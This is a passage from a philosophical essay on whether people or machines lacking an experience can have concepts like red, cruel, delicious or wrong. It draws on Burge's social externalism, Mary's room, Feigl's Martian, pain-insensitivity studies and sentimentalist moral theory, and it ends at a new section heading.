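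Albert's theory is wrong, but it is still a theory about *sofas*. If he had some private concept instead, his theory might be true of whatever that concept stood for, and nobody would need to argue with him. So it seems that a person can have a concept while rejecting what competent speakers treat as its definition. In Burge's account, speakers arrive at that definition through discussion. Some are better than others at drawing distinctions and finding counterexamples, and the rest come to agree with them on reflection. This settles what the word means for everybody, including Albert.

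Bromwich also concludes that Albert doesn't properly *understand* the concept, even though he sorts sofas correctly. He could still have it, as long as a person can have a concept and understand it incompletely. Kent Bach doubts that anyone can. In a note that Rattan quotes in *Intellect and Concept* (2010), Bach accepts that people use *words* they only partly understand, but can't see what understanding a concept would be "over and above possessing it". Rattan develops this worry by suggesting that doubting a proposed definition of a concept means thinking about the concept itself, which seems possible only if you already have it.

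Bach objects to the idea of partial understanding, so his objection is no reason to deny that Albert has the concept. It also has little force against Tom, because he holds no strange theory of colour and accepts everything experts accept. Tom uses "red" for whatever other English speakers use it for and would want to know if his meter went wrong, so on Burge's account he has the concept *red*.

Hardly anyone fails this test, however. A child who has heard only that red is a colour, and who intends to use the word as grown-ups do, can wonder whether her new coat is red. If she has the concept too, Tom didn't need all his study to have it. Burge's account explains how Tom and Ines can disagree, but it leaves open whether Tom fails to grasp anything important about red.

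### If knowing the theory is enough

Perhaps to have a concept is to draw the right conclusions with it, as Peacocke says of *and*. Someone with the concept *red* would infer that a red thing is coloured, that it isn't green in the same place, and that it is closer in colour to an orange thing than to a blue one. Many people born blind can do this, and Tom can do it better than almost anyone.

This kind of account can even cover concepts of experience. Papineau describes an older school of physicalists who held that we think of each conscious state as whatever has certain causes and effects. Seeing red, for instance, would be the state that ripe tomatoes typically cause and that leads people to say "red". They concluded that Mary had all such concepts before she left her room. If they were right, Tom would have *looks red* as well as *red*, so he would understand both sides of the basic equation.

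But it is hard to find an inference about red that a person must accept to have the concept. Albert rejects the central inference that a sofa is for sitting on, and he still has the concept *sofa*. A philosopher who had studied unusual visual systems might even doubt that it is impossible for a thing to look reddish and greenish in the same place, and her doubt would still be about red and green.

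If instead every inference counts, Tom has a different concept from Ines, because he draws thousands of conclusions about red things that would never occur to her. Every other colour scientist, sighted or not, would also have a different concept from hers. The problem about disagreement then returns in a worse form, because it arises between any expert and any beginner.

### If tracking redness is enough

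Jerry Fodor rejected accounts of concept possession that rely on inference. In 2003 he defined having the concept *table* as being able "to think about tables as such". McGinn quotes this definition in *Fodor on Concept Possession* and objects that a concept is distinct from the ability to use it. A person with a splitting headache may be unable to think about tables, but still has the concept *table*. McGinn also complains that the definition relies too heavily on the word "think". Tom's case supports this complaint, since our question was whether he can think about red things *as red*.

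Fodor's wider theory of mind suggests a more definite answer. Ivanov describes a family of views, with Fodor as a leading figure, that treat a simple concept as a symbol in the mind. The symbol stands for red if red things normally cause it to occur, or if its occurrence depends on red things in some other lawful way. The person doesn't need to know any particular truth about red, and it doesn't matter how the symbol comes to depend on red things. Ines's symbol depends on them through her eyes and Tom's through the meter, so on this view Tom has the concept too, as does the imaginary person with complete blindsight.

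But the meter's internal states track red things as reliably as Tom's symbol does. If tracking were enough for having the concept *red*, the meter would have it, and so would a machine that sorts tomatoes by colour.

Defenders can avoid this by requiring the symbol to work as part of a system of thought. Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint would impose this requirement. It holds that if you can think that a tomato is red, and you can also think about a bus, then you can think that the bus is red. Ludwig reports that Peacocke tried to derive the constraint from his own theory. Tom can think that the bus is red, that nothing on the table is red, or that the tomato will be red by Friday, while the meter can only respond to whatever is in front of it.

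With that requirement added, the meter no longer counts as having the concept. But the difference between Tom and his meter is now that he reasons with the symbol, so having a concept must take more than tracking.

Tracking redness may not be necessary for each person either. If Tom's meter broke, he could track redness only through what people told him, but he surely wouldn't lose the concept immediately. A review of Peacocke's *Truly Understood* explains that his later work gives reference and truth a deeper role in understanding. So even a philosopher who starts from what thinkers find compelling may need some link between the concept and the world, though that link could depend on other people.

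### Having the concept without mastering it

In 2009 Derek Ball and Michael Tye both used Burge's ideas to argue against the old-fact reply to Jackson, which holds that Mary gains a new concept when she first sees colour. Ball thinks she already had every relevant concept in her room, including the concept of what it is like to see red, because she could get them from the people she talked to.

Ball gives three arguments, modelled on Burge's, that Mary has the concept before she leaves her room. There, she can think "I don't know what it's like to see red". After her release she thinks "I know what it's like to see red", which seems to be the opposite of the first thought. She can also truly say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." She couldn't have wondered about that without the concept.

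Mary also shares many beliefs with people who see colours, such as the belief that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C. A defender of special experience-based concepts could reply that sighted people have two concepts of seeing red and share only one of them with Mary. But sighted people would then have two versions of every such belief, and nobody notices having two.

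Ball's last argument is that a new concept would give Mary too much new knowledge. For example, she would learn that what it's like to see red is not a number, because she couldn't have had that thought, using the new concept, before she acquired it. But it is hard to imagine this surprising her.

Ball admits that a determined opponent could accept all these consequences, but he thinks anyone who does should also deny that the arthritis patient has the concept *arthritis*, because the arguments are so similar. The arguments apply to Tom with at least as much force, because he has talked with sighted people all his life and *red* applies to ordinary objects that he can pick up.

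Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, grants for the sake of argument that Mary has the concepts, but replies that she hasn't *mastered* them. In Alter's example, Joe knows no chemistry but has heard that water is H2O, while Josie is an expert chemist. Both may know that water is H2O, but only Josie knows it with mastery of the concepts involved. Similarly, Mary could learn many truths about seeing red from other people, but she couldn't know them with mastery until she had seen red herself. Mark Crimmins drew a similar distinction in 1989, arguing that a blind person can have the *idea* of red but not the *concept*.

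Tye had anticipated this reply and thought it failed. Suppose you point at a tree and say "That's an elm", relying on a friend who is the world's leading authority on elms. Years later you become the leading authority, point at the same tree, and say the same thing. You now grasp the concept better, but you haven't discovered that the tree is an elm, because you knew that already. Likewise, if Mary gains only mastery of a concept, she doesn't discover anything.

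Alter answers with an example adapted from Thomas Nagel. A reliable source tells an ancient Greek philosopher that matter is energy, and later teaches him the physics behind it. He already knew that matter is energy, but it seems natural to say he has now made a discovery.

Ball replied that the Greek's discoveries are the many facts of physics he hadn't heard before. Alter can't say the same of Mary, because he has granted that she learns no new facts. The Greek also wouldn't say "I never knew that matter is energy, but now I know", whereas Mary would naturally say that about what it is like to see red. Ball seems right that the examples don't match Mary's. They support the claim that people can have a concept without mastering it, but they don't explain why Mary's progress feels so much like finding something out.

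The two also disagree about what a person without mastery can work out. Alter points out that someone who has merely heard of prime numbers can't prove that there are infinitely many, however well they reason, yet we don't conclude that the proof needs some further fact about the world. According to a similar reply to Jackson, which Alter mentions, the physical facts might be enough to work out what seeing red is like, and Mary might fail only because she hasn't mastered the concepts she needs. Alter says Gabriel Rabin has defended a related reply, but doubts that this approach rescues physicalism. Even after Mary has mastered the concept, she might study every physical fact about a Martian and still not know whether it was having the same experience.

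Ball objects that "lack of mastery" covers too many different shortcomings to explain what a person can't deduce. Someone who thinks 1 is a prime number hasn't fully mastered the concept, but could easily follow the proof.

Ball also doubts that experience has a special connection with colour concepts. If Tom hasn't mastered *red* because he has never seen it, then perhaps a botanist who has only read about elms hasn't mastered *elm*. But the botanist could have learned everything in the books by touch, and we would probably say the books were enough. Alter's best reply is that no book or person can tell Tom how red looks, whereas the arthritis patient can learn from his doctor all that the doctor knows about where arthritis occurs.

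Ball imagines Lonely Mary, who has never met anyone and has discovered all of science by herself. She works out that a certain brain state, R, must come with some experience, and she introduces the name "Q" for what it is like to be in R. Ball thinks that she now has the concept, without deferring to anybody. Alter disagrees, because "John's favourite experience" might refer to the same thing, and a person could use that phrase without having the sort of concept that Mary gains on her release.

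This is a good objection for concepts of experience, because knowing what red looks like plausibly takes more than having a name for it. It has much less force for *red* itself. Tom doesn't think of red only as "the property my meter responds to", since he would agree that the meter could be wrong. He knows how red is related to other colours, what it does to light, and why people paint fire engines with it. He and sighted people can correct each other about it. All this makes more sense if he has the concept *red* but doesn't know what red looks like than if he has spent his career thinking about something else. Peacocke's condition would then describe how sighted people have the concept, not what having it requires of everyone.

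### Artificial thinkers

A language model trained only on text can't see colours or measure them, so whether it has the concept *red* seems to depend on the people who wrote the text. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argues that a model such as GPT-3, which only performs tasks with words, can't represent the objects and properties that the words are about. A chatbot may be different, because its task can concern the world outside language. If it does, the chatbot could acquire our concepts in the way Burge describes, by sharing a language with us, even though it never perceives anything.

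Suppose a chatbot takes orders for a paint shop. It succeeds when customers get the red they wanted and fails when they get orange. On Butlin's view, this task gives it something that a program for completing sentences lacks, even if the two produce many of the same words. The packing machine also has a task that concerns red things, but it has no language, so it can't borrow a concept from anyone.

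Deference may require more of the chatbot than sharing a language, though. The arthritis patient defers to his doctor because he wants to use the word correctly and has reason to think she knows better. A chatbot that gave way to every customer who complained, including the colour-blind ones, would not be deferring in this way. It would have to treat some people as better judges than others, and perhaps also care about getting the colour right.

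*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (David Chalmers, 2023) takes up the more general question of whether something without any senses could think at all, and argues that it could. A "pure thinker" that had never sensed anything might still do mathematics, for instance, so a lack of senses isn't enough to show that a language model can't think. McGinn similarly told a reader that our concepts, especially logical and mathematical ones, would survive the loss of all our senses.

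A pure thinker might still lack the concept *red*. It might prove theorems about the distances between points in a three-dimensional space without knowing that the points were colours. To think about red, it would need some connection with red things, or with someone who had seen them.

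## An observer who predicts compassion and guilt but has never felt them

Tom can identify red things without ever having seen red. Herbert Feigl's Martian is in a similar position with human feelings. Feigl borrowed the example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Feigl's 1958 version. In it, a Martian that has no compassion or piety watches people commemorate the armistice that ended the First World War. Its physical science is so complete that it can predict everything they do and say, including who will cry and when, and what each widow would answer if asked why she had come.

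Feigl thought that the Martian was missing very little. Because it has never had these feelings, it could not recognise compassion in itself and name it. But it can still infer what the people in the crowd are feeling, without having to guess from feelings of its own. Physicists also know about electric currents by inference, since nobody is directly aware of what a current is in itself. Feigl accepted that having similar feelings helps us to guess quickly what other people feel, but added that we have to check such guesses against what people do, and that an extrovert may have to reverse a first guess about an introvert completely.

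Feigl was asking about the crowd's feelings, but those feelings are also about the soldiers and their families. People feel compassion because young men died horribly and their families are still grieving. So the Martian might not know what compassion is like, or it might not know what calls for compassion. The latter depends on what happened to the soldiers and how we should treat the people they left behind.

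Someone can know either of these without the other. Suppose a drug gave the Martian an hour of intense guilt, although it had done nothing wrong. It would then know what guilt is like, but it would be no better at telling which acts are wrong. Attending to a feeling can even distract someone from others. As a boy, the philosopher Martin Buber used to slip into his grandparents' stable and give his whole attention to a grey horse as he stroked it. One day he noticed how much fun he was having and became conscious of his own hand. The next day the horse did not raise its head to him, and he felt that it had judged him. Similarly, a man at the ceremony who is absorbed in how compassionate he feels may not notice that a widow needs a chair.

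### Imagining and noticing

If Mary gains only abilities when she first sees red, a Martian that felt compassion for the first time would presumably gain only abilities too, such as remembering and imagining the feeling. But responding well to other people also takes skill. We have to imagine what it is like to be in a victim's position and notice what matters in a new kind of case. It isn't obvious that the Martian lacks these skills, because it can already predict what people who have them will say.

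Suppose a woman at the ceremony holds up a photograph of her brother. The army shot him for desertion, and his name is not on the memorial. Nothing like this has happened in the town before. Ines, who is in the crowd, immediately thinks it would be cruel to make the woman put the photograph away. The Martian predicted that Ines would think so, and it knew which details would strike her. It works from the state of Ines's brain, so it didn't need a record of past verdicts.

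However, the Martian learns from this method what Ines will notice, which may not be what matters. If Ines were callous, the Martian would predict just as accurately that she would see only a nuisance. If it predicted kinder people's reactions instead, it would need a way to tell whose judgement to trust, as Tom did with his list of moral verdicts.

Chappell (2008), in *Moral Perception*, gives a reason to think that a being without the right experiences could still work out what matters by inference, though more slowly. Chappell argues that much of what we call perception, including moral perception, is pattern recognition. A fluent reader recognises the word "bread" at a glance, while a beginner has to spell it out. Similarly, a colour scientist with enough data could calculate that a surface is green without seeing its colour. Chappell describes perception as a quick route to "many of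 the same epistemic destinations" as inference.

But Chappell's scientist studies the green surface itself, whereas the Martian studies how people react to an act. To be like the scientist, the Martian would have to work out that an act is cruel from what it does to the victim. In Feigl's story, the Martian has all the physical information it would need for this, but Feigl doesn't say whether it knows what to look for.

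Imagination raises a similar problem. When Ines imagines being the woman with the photograph, she uses her own feelings as a guide to the woman's. If this only helps her predict what the woman will feel and do, the Martian can manage without it. But Ines may also learn something about how the woman deserves to be treated, and then the Martian would need another way to learn this.

### Feeling as a way of seeing value

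Mark Johnston, who introduced the term "response-dependent", thinks that feelings reveal value. In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) argues that people who lack the appropriate feelings are "aspect-blind", so the world looks more neutral to them than it is. This is a moral counterpart of the acquaintance reply, on which Mary first becomes acquainted with a quality when she sees red. On Johnston's view, the Martian has missed both the feeling and the value it reveals.

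Johnston's main examples are the beautiful, the charming, the banal and the horrific, in the very specific forms they take in particular things. He thinks these values have to move us before we can judge them properly, just as we need to see cherry red to make many judgements about its nature. In his moral example, experienced target shooters often wince and miss when they first aim at an animal. Johnston takes their revulsion to reveal something about damaging another creature's body, and says that new hunters have to learn not to attend to it.

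Johnston's argument starts from the way feelings make our actions intelligible to us. Someone might have a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, without wanting to open any doors or enjoying the feel of the knobs. They might act on the urge and still find their behaviour baffling, and Johnston thinks it would remain baffling even if satisfying the urge were pleasant. Revulsion at hurting someone, by contrast, makes holding back seem fitting. The revulsion also seems worth keeping, whereas nothing about the urge would give them a reason to want it back once it had faded.

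Johnston explains the difference by comparing feeling with perception. If you hear people talking through a wall, your belief that they are there makes sense to you. If you suddenly became clairvoyant and were convinced they were there without hearing or picturing anything, the same belief would seem to have no basis. Feelings make sense of our actions because, unlike bare urges, they present something as good or bad.

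Johnston allows that a clairvoyant could come to trust their convictions by finding them reliable. The Martian could likewise have excellent grounds for believing that an act is cruel, even if nothing in its experience presents the act that way. Johnston thinks that people who do the right thing without any feeling for it are admirable but that their lack of feeling is a defect. He compares them to an archer who has no fingers but still hits the target and wins a gold medal.

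Johnston also argues that the basic equation fails for values of this kind. Suppose a landscape is beautiful if and only if it would produce a certain response in us. If the response is an experience of the landscape's beauty, then beauty is a disposition to produce an experience of that same disposition, and Johnston thinks a property can't contain itself in this way. If the response is only a pleasant state of mind, then calling the landscape beautiful is like calling a tea pleasantly hallucinogenic. But if the tea affects only you, you conclude that it is hallucinogenic for you, whereas if the landscape moves only you, you conclude that either you were wrong about it or the others are missing something. The Martian knows exactly which states of mind the tea and the landscape cause, so if Johnston is right, it knows everything about the tea's effect but may know nothing about the landscape's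 beauty.

Other philosophers doubt that Johnston has ruled out the alternatives. Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replies that rival accounts may explain Johnston's starting points equally well, and that a feeling could reveal a value without our literally sensing it. Carman, in *What's really disgusting*, defends the dispositional account that Johnston rejects, and points out that finding something disgusting involves both a particular experience and a judgement that the thing has little or no value. A defender of the basic equation could use this to explain why we argue about what is disgusting but not about the effects of tea. Whiting, in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, denies that emotions are perceptions. We perceive things in a particular way, such as by sight or hearing, and Whiting argues that we can't perceive value through the five senses or through feeling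 itself.

The doorknob example suggests that we need more than an urge to make sense of what we do, but it is weaker evidence that only feeling can tell us what is good or bad. Johnston describes a lecturer who has lost all feeling for a course but still believes it is worth teaching. However, the lecturer presumably cared about the course once, while the Martian has never cared about anything of the kind.

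### Moral facts under other concepts

According to the old-fact reply, Mary already knew the facts about seeing red under scientific concepts. Similarly, the Martian may already know the moral facts under concepts of its own. Suppose, to take a crude example, that being cruel is just causing suffering for fun. The Martian can tell which acts cause suffering and which brain states count as having fun, so it would know the same fact that Ines knows when she thinks a bully's prank was cruel, even though the Martian has never thought of anything as cruel.

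*Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* (Kauppinen, 2013) distinguishes moral beliefs from moral intuitions, which are emotional experiences in which an act *seems* wrong. Such intuitions might be new to the Martian if it came to share Ines's way of thinking. Kauppinen already believed that it was wrong to bomb civilians indiscriminately before reading survivors' descriptions of what the atomic bomb did to people in Hiroshima. The descriptions made the bombing seem wrong, which felt quite different from merely believing it, and made Kauppinen more confident in the belief. The Martian could read the same descriptions and predict their effect on every reader, but nothing would seem wrong to it in this way.

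Kauppinen allows that murder might seem worse than lying even to someone with no moral feelings, but only as a "social intuition", a sense that people who care about morality would disapprove more of the murder. The Martian's predictions give it a very accurate version of this. Kauppinen leaves open that such a person could have moral beliefs, because people can also form them by reasoning or by accepting what others tell them.

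Anyone who gives the moral version of the old-fact reply has to say which of the facts the Martian knows are the moral ones, a difficulty that doesn't arise in the same way for colour. "People condemn this act" can't be the fact that the act is wrong, because people sometimes condemn the innocent. "This act causes suffering for fun" is a better candidate for cruelty, but we chose it by thinking about cruelty. If the Martian can't do that kind of thinking, it may know the moral facts without being able to pick them out.

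Even Ines can't always tell from her feelings whether an act is good or bad. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* contrasts moral responses with colour vision. Nobody can try to see a white table as black, or would have any reason to. But we can ask someone to look again at an act that seemed bad, and they may come to see it as good. Ines may therefore have to reason about whether her feelings fit the act, and a being without feelings might be able to follow much of that reasoning.

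### Guilt, pain and people who have never felt pain

The comparison with Mary works better for some feelings than for others. Guilt usually involves the thought that you have done something wrong, and that thought may be mistaken, as when someone who survives a shipwreck feels guilty for being alive. So knowing what guilt is like does not tell you what is wrong. Pain doesn't depend on a moral judgement. Much of what is bad about burning someone's hand is how it feels to them, so a person who doesn't know how burns feel may be missing part of the reason not to cause them.

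According to MedlinePlus' *Channelopathy-associated congenital insensitivity to pain*, people with this inherited condition never feel pain in any part of the body when they are injured, though they can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold. They are almost the reverse of a hypothetical Martian that feels pain but has no compassion, since most of them can presumably feel compassion for people in pain without ever having felt it themselves.

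Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how well such people judge other people's pain in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients' pain ratings for situations described in words did not differ from those of a comparison group, and the patients were about as likely to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody could be seen or heard reacting, their ratings were significantly lower and more varied, and they found the clips less upsetting.

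This pattern resembles findings about people born blind, who know much about colour from what others say. Anyone can learn from conversation that slamming a finger in a door hurts badly, and a grimace shows that someone is in pain. In the silent clips, the patients had only the injury to judge from. Those who scored higher for emotional empathy also judged the pain to be greater, but the comparison group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily need normal experience of pain to perceive it in others and feel empathy, but that without it they may greatly underestimate pain when emotional cues are missing. "Underestimate" here means giving lower ratings than people who feel pain, since the study had no separate measure of how much each event hurt.

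Paul, a man who has never felt pain, says in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes* that he finds it hard to show empathy to someone in pain. As a child, he once broke his own fingers because his parents wouldn't give him a snack.

Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned patients' brains in a later study (2009). *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy, reports that seeing other people's pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in both patients and the comparison group. Both areas also respond when people are in pain themselves. Activity in other areas differed between the groups. According to the British Psychological Society, patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline areas that people use to take another person's perspective, and the researchers suggested that this activity made up for their inability to simulate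 the sensation of pain.

The shared activity doesn't show that the patients felt anything like pain. NOI Group's *hard to ignore* quotes a study in which researchers applied normally painful pressure to people with the condition. The usual "pain" areas became active as they do in anyone else, although they felt no pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that the insula and cingulate cortex may respond to anything that seems important.

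Researchers have also tried temporarily reducing ordinary people's pain, with mixed results. One study's title reports that hypnotic pain relief reduced brain responses to other people's pain. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, a sham painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 people did not reduce their empathy when they saw pictures of injured right hands. The participants in these experiments all remembered what pain was like, so the results provide little evidence about someone who never knew. More pain does not always bring more sympathy, either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found lower scores for empathic concern among people with such injuries than among healthy people, though the injuries themselves may have contributed.

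The patients show that people can know that burning someone is bad without knowing how a burn feels, though they may be worse at judging how bad a particular burn is. But they do have some experience of suffering. Danziger and colleagues describe them only as "largely" without the usual pains, and the patients have presumably been frightened or grieved for someone. They can use those experiences to imagine why a person would want pain to stop. A Martian with no emotions would have no such experiences to use.

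### Taking someone's word for it

People with this condition often have to take other people's word for how much something hurts, and nobody thinks the worse of them for it. It doesn't seem wrong for Tom to do the same with the colour of a tile. Taking someone's word that an act is wrong seems odder. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

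Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she doesn't understand why. To understand why, she would have to be able to explain the reasons in her own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case for herself. If she next wondered whether to wear leather, she would have to ask her friend again.

Tom's reliance on other people doesn't have this drawback. Ines can see that tile 6 is red, but she can't explain why it is, so Tom isn't missing an explanation that she could give him. But acts are wrong because of something else about them, such as the suffering they cause. Someone who knows only that an act is wrong is missing an explanation that other people may be able to give.

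The Martian makes it harder to say what understanding requires, because it can repeat any explanation a thoughtful person would give. If someone asks why it would be cruel to make the woman put away her brother's photograph, the Martian can answer that she is grieving and that this is her only chance to have the town remember him. It can also say what Ines would conclude about any similar case. But it gets all these answers by predicting Ines, so it relies on her much as Eleanor relies on her friend. If it believes that taking the photograph away would be cruel, its reason is that Ines would say so, but her saying so isn't what would make the act cruel.

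Suppose the Martian stops predicting people's reactions and reasons from the woman's situation. It notes that she is grieving and harming nobody, and that losing the photograph would make her grief worse, so it concludes that taking it would be cruel, still without feeling anything. This Martian does seem to understand why the act would be cruel, since the abilities Hills describes are intellectual. Johnston might reply that the Martian would never have treated her grief as a reason if someone with feelings hadn't first seen that it was one. Kauppinen suggests that people who can't have moral intuitions may need other people's testimony to justify their moral beliefs, or even for those beliefs to be about right and wrong at all. If that is also true of the Martian, it can reason about the woman without consulting Ines, but it still depends on people like Ines for its moral concepts.

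## Whether delicious, funny and wrong can be grasped without the reaction

Unlike the Martian at the ceremony, who could study people, the aliens Lenman (1999) imagines in *The Externalist and the Amoralist* know nothing about life on Earth. They also have no need to eat. Out of pure curiosity, their scientists are investigating a property that Lenman calls Gness, which exactly the things people find delicious have. Chefs would be excited if the results reached Earth.

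Lenman denies that the aliens are investigating deliciousness, which "is not one of their concepts at all". We could connect Gness with deliciousness only because of how G foods taste to us. However much the aliens discover about Gness, they can't know, as we can, that G things are yummy.

One reply, like the old-fact reply about Mary, is that the aliens have been studying deliciousness under another concept. This works only if Gness and deliciousness are the same property, and Lenman says only that the same things have both. Suppose people had evolved differently and G foods tasted of soap. If those foods would still be G but no longer delicious, Gness and deliciousness are two properties, and Lenman is right about what the aliens are studying. But if "delicious" is tied to the tastes people actually have, the foods would still be delicious, and there may be only one property.

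Either way, the reply doesn't give the aliens the concept. An alien who knew that mangoes are G and then learned the word "delicious" could rationally wonder whether mangoes are delicious.

But the aliens may lack the concept because they have never tasted anything, or because they have never heard of anyone who has. If they started receiving our cookery programmes, they could ask whether G foods are the ones people call delicious, and they would be in much the same position as Tom with "red".

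McGonigal (2005), in *Moral facts and suitably informed subjects*, gives a reason to think that this contact matters. If a Martian had a sense that we lack, which detected some grouping of sonar properties, we couldn't work out which things have the quality it senses by asking ourselves what such a creature would say. We would have to spend time with it while it pointed out examples and corrected our guesses. McGonigal concludes that we can borrow a concept only from actual beings who respond to things directly, not from merely possible ones. On this view, Lenman's aliens have nobody to borrow from until the broadcasts arrive.

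### Four candidate conditions

Suppose a concept C goes with a reaction R. There are at least four things that having C might require of a thinker:

1. **The reaction now:** she is having R to the thing she is thinking about.
2. **The reaction in the past:** she has had R at some time.
3. **A disposition:** she would have R to suitable things in suitable conditions, even if she never has yet.
4. **Knowledge only:** she knows, through contact with people who have R, that they have it and what produces it.

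A person can have either a past reaction or a disposition to react without the other. Mary's eyes work, so in her room she is disposed to see red things as red, but she has never done so. Someone who went blind at thirty has seen red but can't see it any more. Tom has neither the disposition nor a past reaction, only the knowledge.

### Delicious

A cook with a heavy cold can plan a delicious dinner, so having the concept *delicious* doesn't require having the reaction at the time. It doesn't seem to require a disposition to have the reaction either. A chef who permanently loses her sense of taste still has the concept, and uses it when she thinks about what she has lost.

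Someone who has been fed through a tube since birth is a harder case. She could learn which dishes people call delicious and write a reliable restaurant guide. If deference is enough, she has the concept. But Tom knows a great deal about red besides how it looks, and there is less to know about deliciousness besides how it tastes. People seek out delicious food and ask for more of it, but they do the same with food that is merely fashionable. The main difference is that they enjoy the taste of delicious food, and she knows that enjoyment only by description.

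Still, she has presumably enjoyed music or a warm bath, and can think of deliciousness as a similar enjoyment that comes from food. Lenman's aliens might be able to do the same, if they enjoy anything. So *delicious* is good support for requiring a past reaction or a disposition to react, but only if "having the concept" means understanding it without relying on other people.

### Funny and disgusting

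A comedian who has told a joke two hundred times can know it is funny without being amused by it. But someone who has never been amused faces a difficulty in grasping *funny* that doesn't arise for *delicious*.

McDowell (1987), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, objects to explaining the concept *funny* by saying that people feel amused and then treat funniness as a feature of the joke. This explanation works only if we can say what amusement is without using the concept. Amusement isn't just an inclination to laugh, because people also laugh from embarrassment. Perhaps we can identify it only as finding something funny. McDowell doesn't insist on this, but if it is true, neither the feeling nor the feature comes first in the explanation. Simon Blackburn had asked whether values are the parents of our feelings or their children, and McDowell suggests that funniness and amusement may be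 siblings. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, reports that David Wiggins similarly calls them "made for one another".

If amusement and funniness can only be understood together, a Martian couldn't first find out what amusement is and then use this to work out what "funny" means. It could use a brain scanner to distinguish amused laughter from nervous laughter, but only after someone had told it which was which. It would have to learn the concepts of amusement and funniness together, from people who already had them.

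McDowell also thinks that having the concept takes some inkling of what makes things *really* funny, not just grouping things by the reaction they get. We develop this inkling by being amused and reflecting on our amusement. Outside standards such as good taste are not much help, because a joke in terrible taste can be extremely funny. Asked whether a joke deserved its laugh, the Martian could only predict what people with a good sense of humour would say, and the basic equation wouldn't help it find them. Jaffro points out that "funny" can harmlessly appear on both sides of the equation, but that if we also count only observers who have a sense of the comic, we assume what we were trying to explain.

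*Disgusting* may be easier to learn without having the reaction. McDowell finds it plausible that we can understand disgust, or at least nausea, without already having the idea of disgustingness. Someone who had never felt disgust could first learn that it turns the stomach and makes people recoil, and then learn that disgusting things are the ones that cause it. She wouldn't know how disgust feels, but she might not be missing much else. Carman holds that finding something disgusting includes judging that it has little value. If that's right, the concept would be harder to learn this way.

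### Cruel

An act is cruel mainly because of the victim's suffering and the attitude of the person who causes it, though witnesses often react with horror or anger. A Martian that had suffered but never felt horror might therefore understand *cruel* better than one that felt horror at the right moments but didn't know what suffering was.

Alison Denham, whose theory McGonigal criticises, thinks that the ideal moral judge sees an act's cruelty as a pattern in the facts and doesn't infer it, just as we see a rabbit in the lines of a cartoon without consulting a rule. Denham says that someone who can never judge in this direct way either lacks moral concepts or borrows them from people who can, as people born blind borrow colour concepts.

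But Denham also says that the ideal judge is perfectly informed and that none of us is. McGonigal argues that we would then all be borrowing our moral concepts from people who don't exist, which is impossible. One solution is to allow that ordinary people sometimes see the pattern too. The Martian might then learn from Ines to recognise cruelty, as an apprentice learns from a mechanic to hear what is wrong with an engine. The Martian might not need to feel anything to do this, since one can see the rabbit in a cartoon without caring about rabbits.

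### Wrong: the case for feeling

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgements or concepts depend on emotions, so they place *wrong* closer to *funny* than to *square*. McDowell and Wiggins support a view of this kind by comparing values with colours. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* identifies three similarities behind the comparison. We can't explain what colours or values are without mentioning human responses. Both are still there when nobody is responding, so an insult that nobody notices is still rude, just as a buried ruby is still red. We also often see that something is red or rude without working it out.

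Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, describes McDowell's proposal as treating moral qualities as "dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents". McDowell therefore doesn't mean that wrong acts are simply those that people disapprove of. *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* contrasts this kind of view with one on which a value merely elicits a response. Part of the explanation for a merited response is that one rationally ought to have it.

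The knowledge-only condition is too weak for *wrong*, because Tom would also need some idea of which acts deserve disapproval, and a longer list of verdicts wouldn't give him that.

Jesse Prinz connects the concept with feeling more directly. On his view, to judge that an act is wrong is to be disposed to feel blame towards someone else who does it, or guilt if you do it yourself. This is the disposition condition applied to each moral judgement. It allows people to make moral judgements without feeling anything at the time. Ines can read about a tax fraud, feel nothing, and still judge that it was wrong, because she would be angry if she thought about the people it harmed. But if Tom has no disposition to blame anyone or feel guilty, then on this view he has never judged anything to be wrong.

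Prinz bases this partly on experiments, which Eggers (2022) examines in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*. In some, a disgusting drink made people's moral judgements harsher, and irritating music made them more negative. In Jonathan Haidt's interviews, students condemned a brother and sister for having sex, even though the story was designed so that nobody was harmed. Many still condemned them after admitting they couldn't give a good reason.

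Eggers doubts that these results support Prinz. Other researchers have failed to reproduce some of the effects of disgust. The students may also have still believed the reasons they gave. One mentioned the risk of a disabled child. When the interviewer replied that the couple had used two kinds of contraception, the student answered that the safest sex is abstinence. That student may still have thought that even a tiny risk was too much.

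Even if emotions influence moral judgements, it doesn't follow that the judgements consist of emotions. Fear can make people overestimate the chance of a plane crash, but the resulting belief isn't a kind of fear. Prinz himself found that disgust affected judgements about "crimes against nature" while anger affected judgements about crimes against people. If a moral judgement is the emotion, he has to explain why we use the single concept *wrong* in both cases.

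Sedgwick, in *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation*, describes a less demanding version of sentimentalism, in which judging an act wrong is believing that guilt would be a fitting response to it. Someone can believe this without feeling guilt or being disposed to feel it. This version also helps to explain why people argue about what is wrong, because they can disagree about which feelings are fitting. Tom could make moral judgements of this kind if he understood guilt well enough to think about when it is fitting.

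### Wrong: the case for reasons

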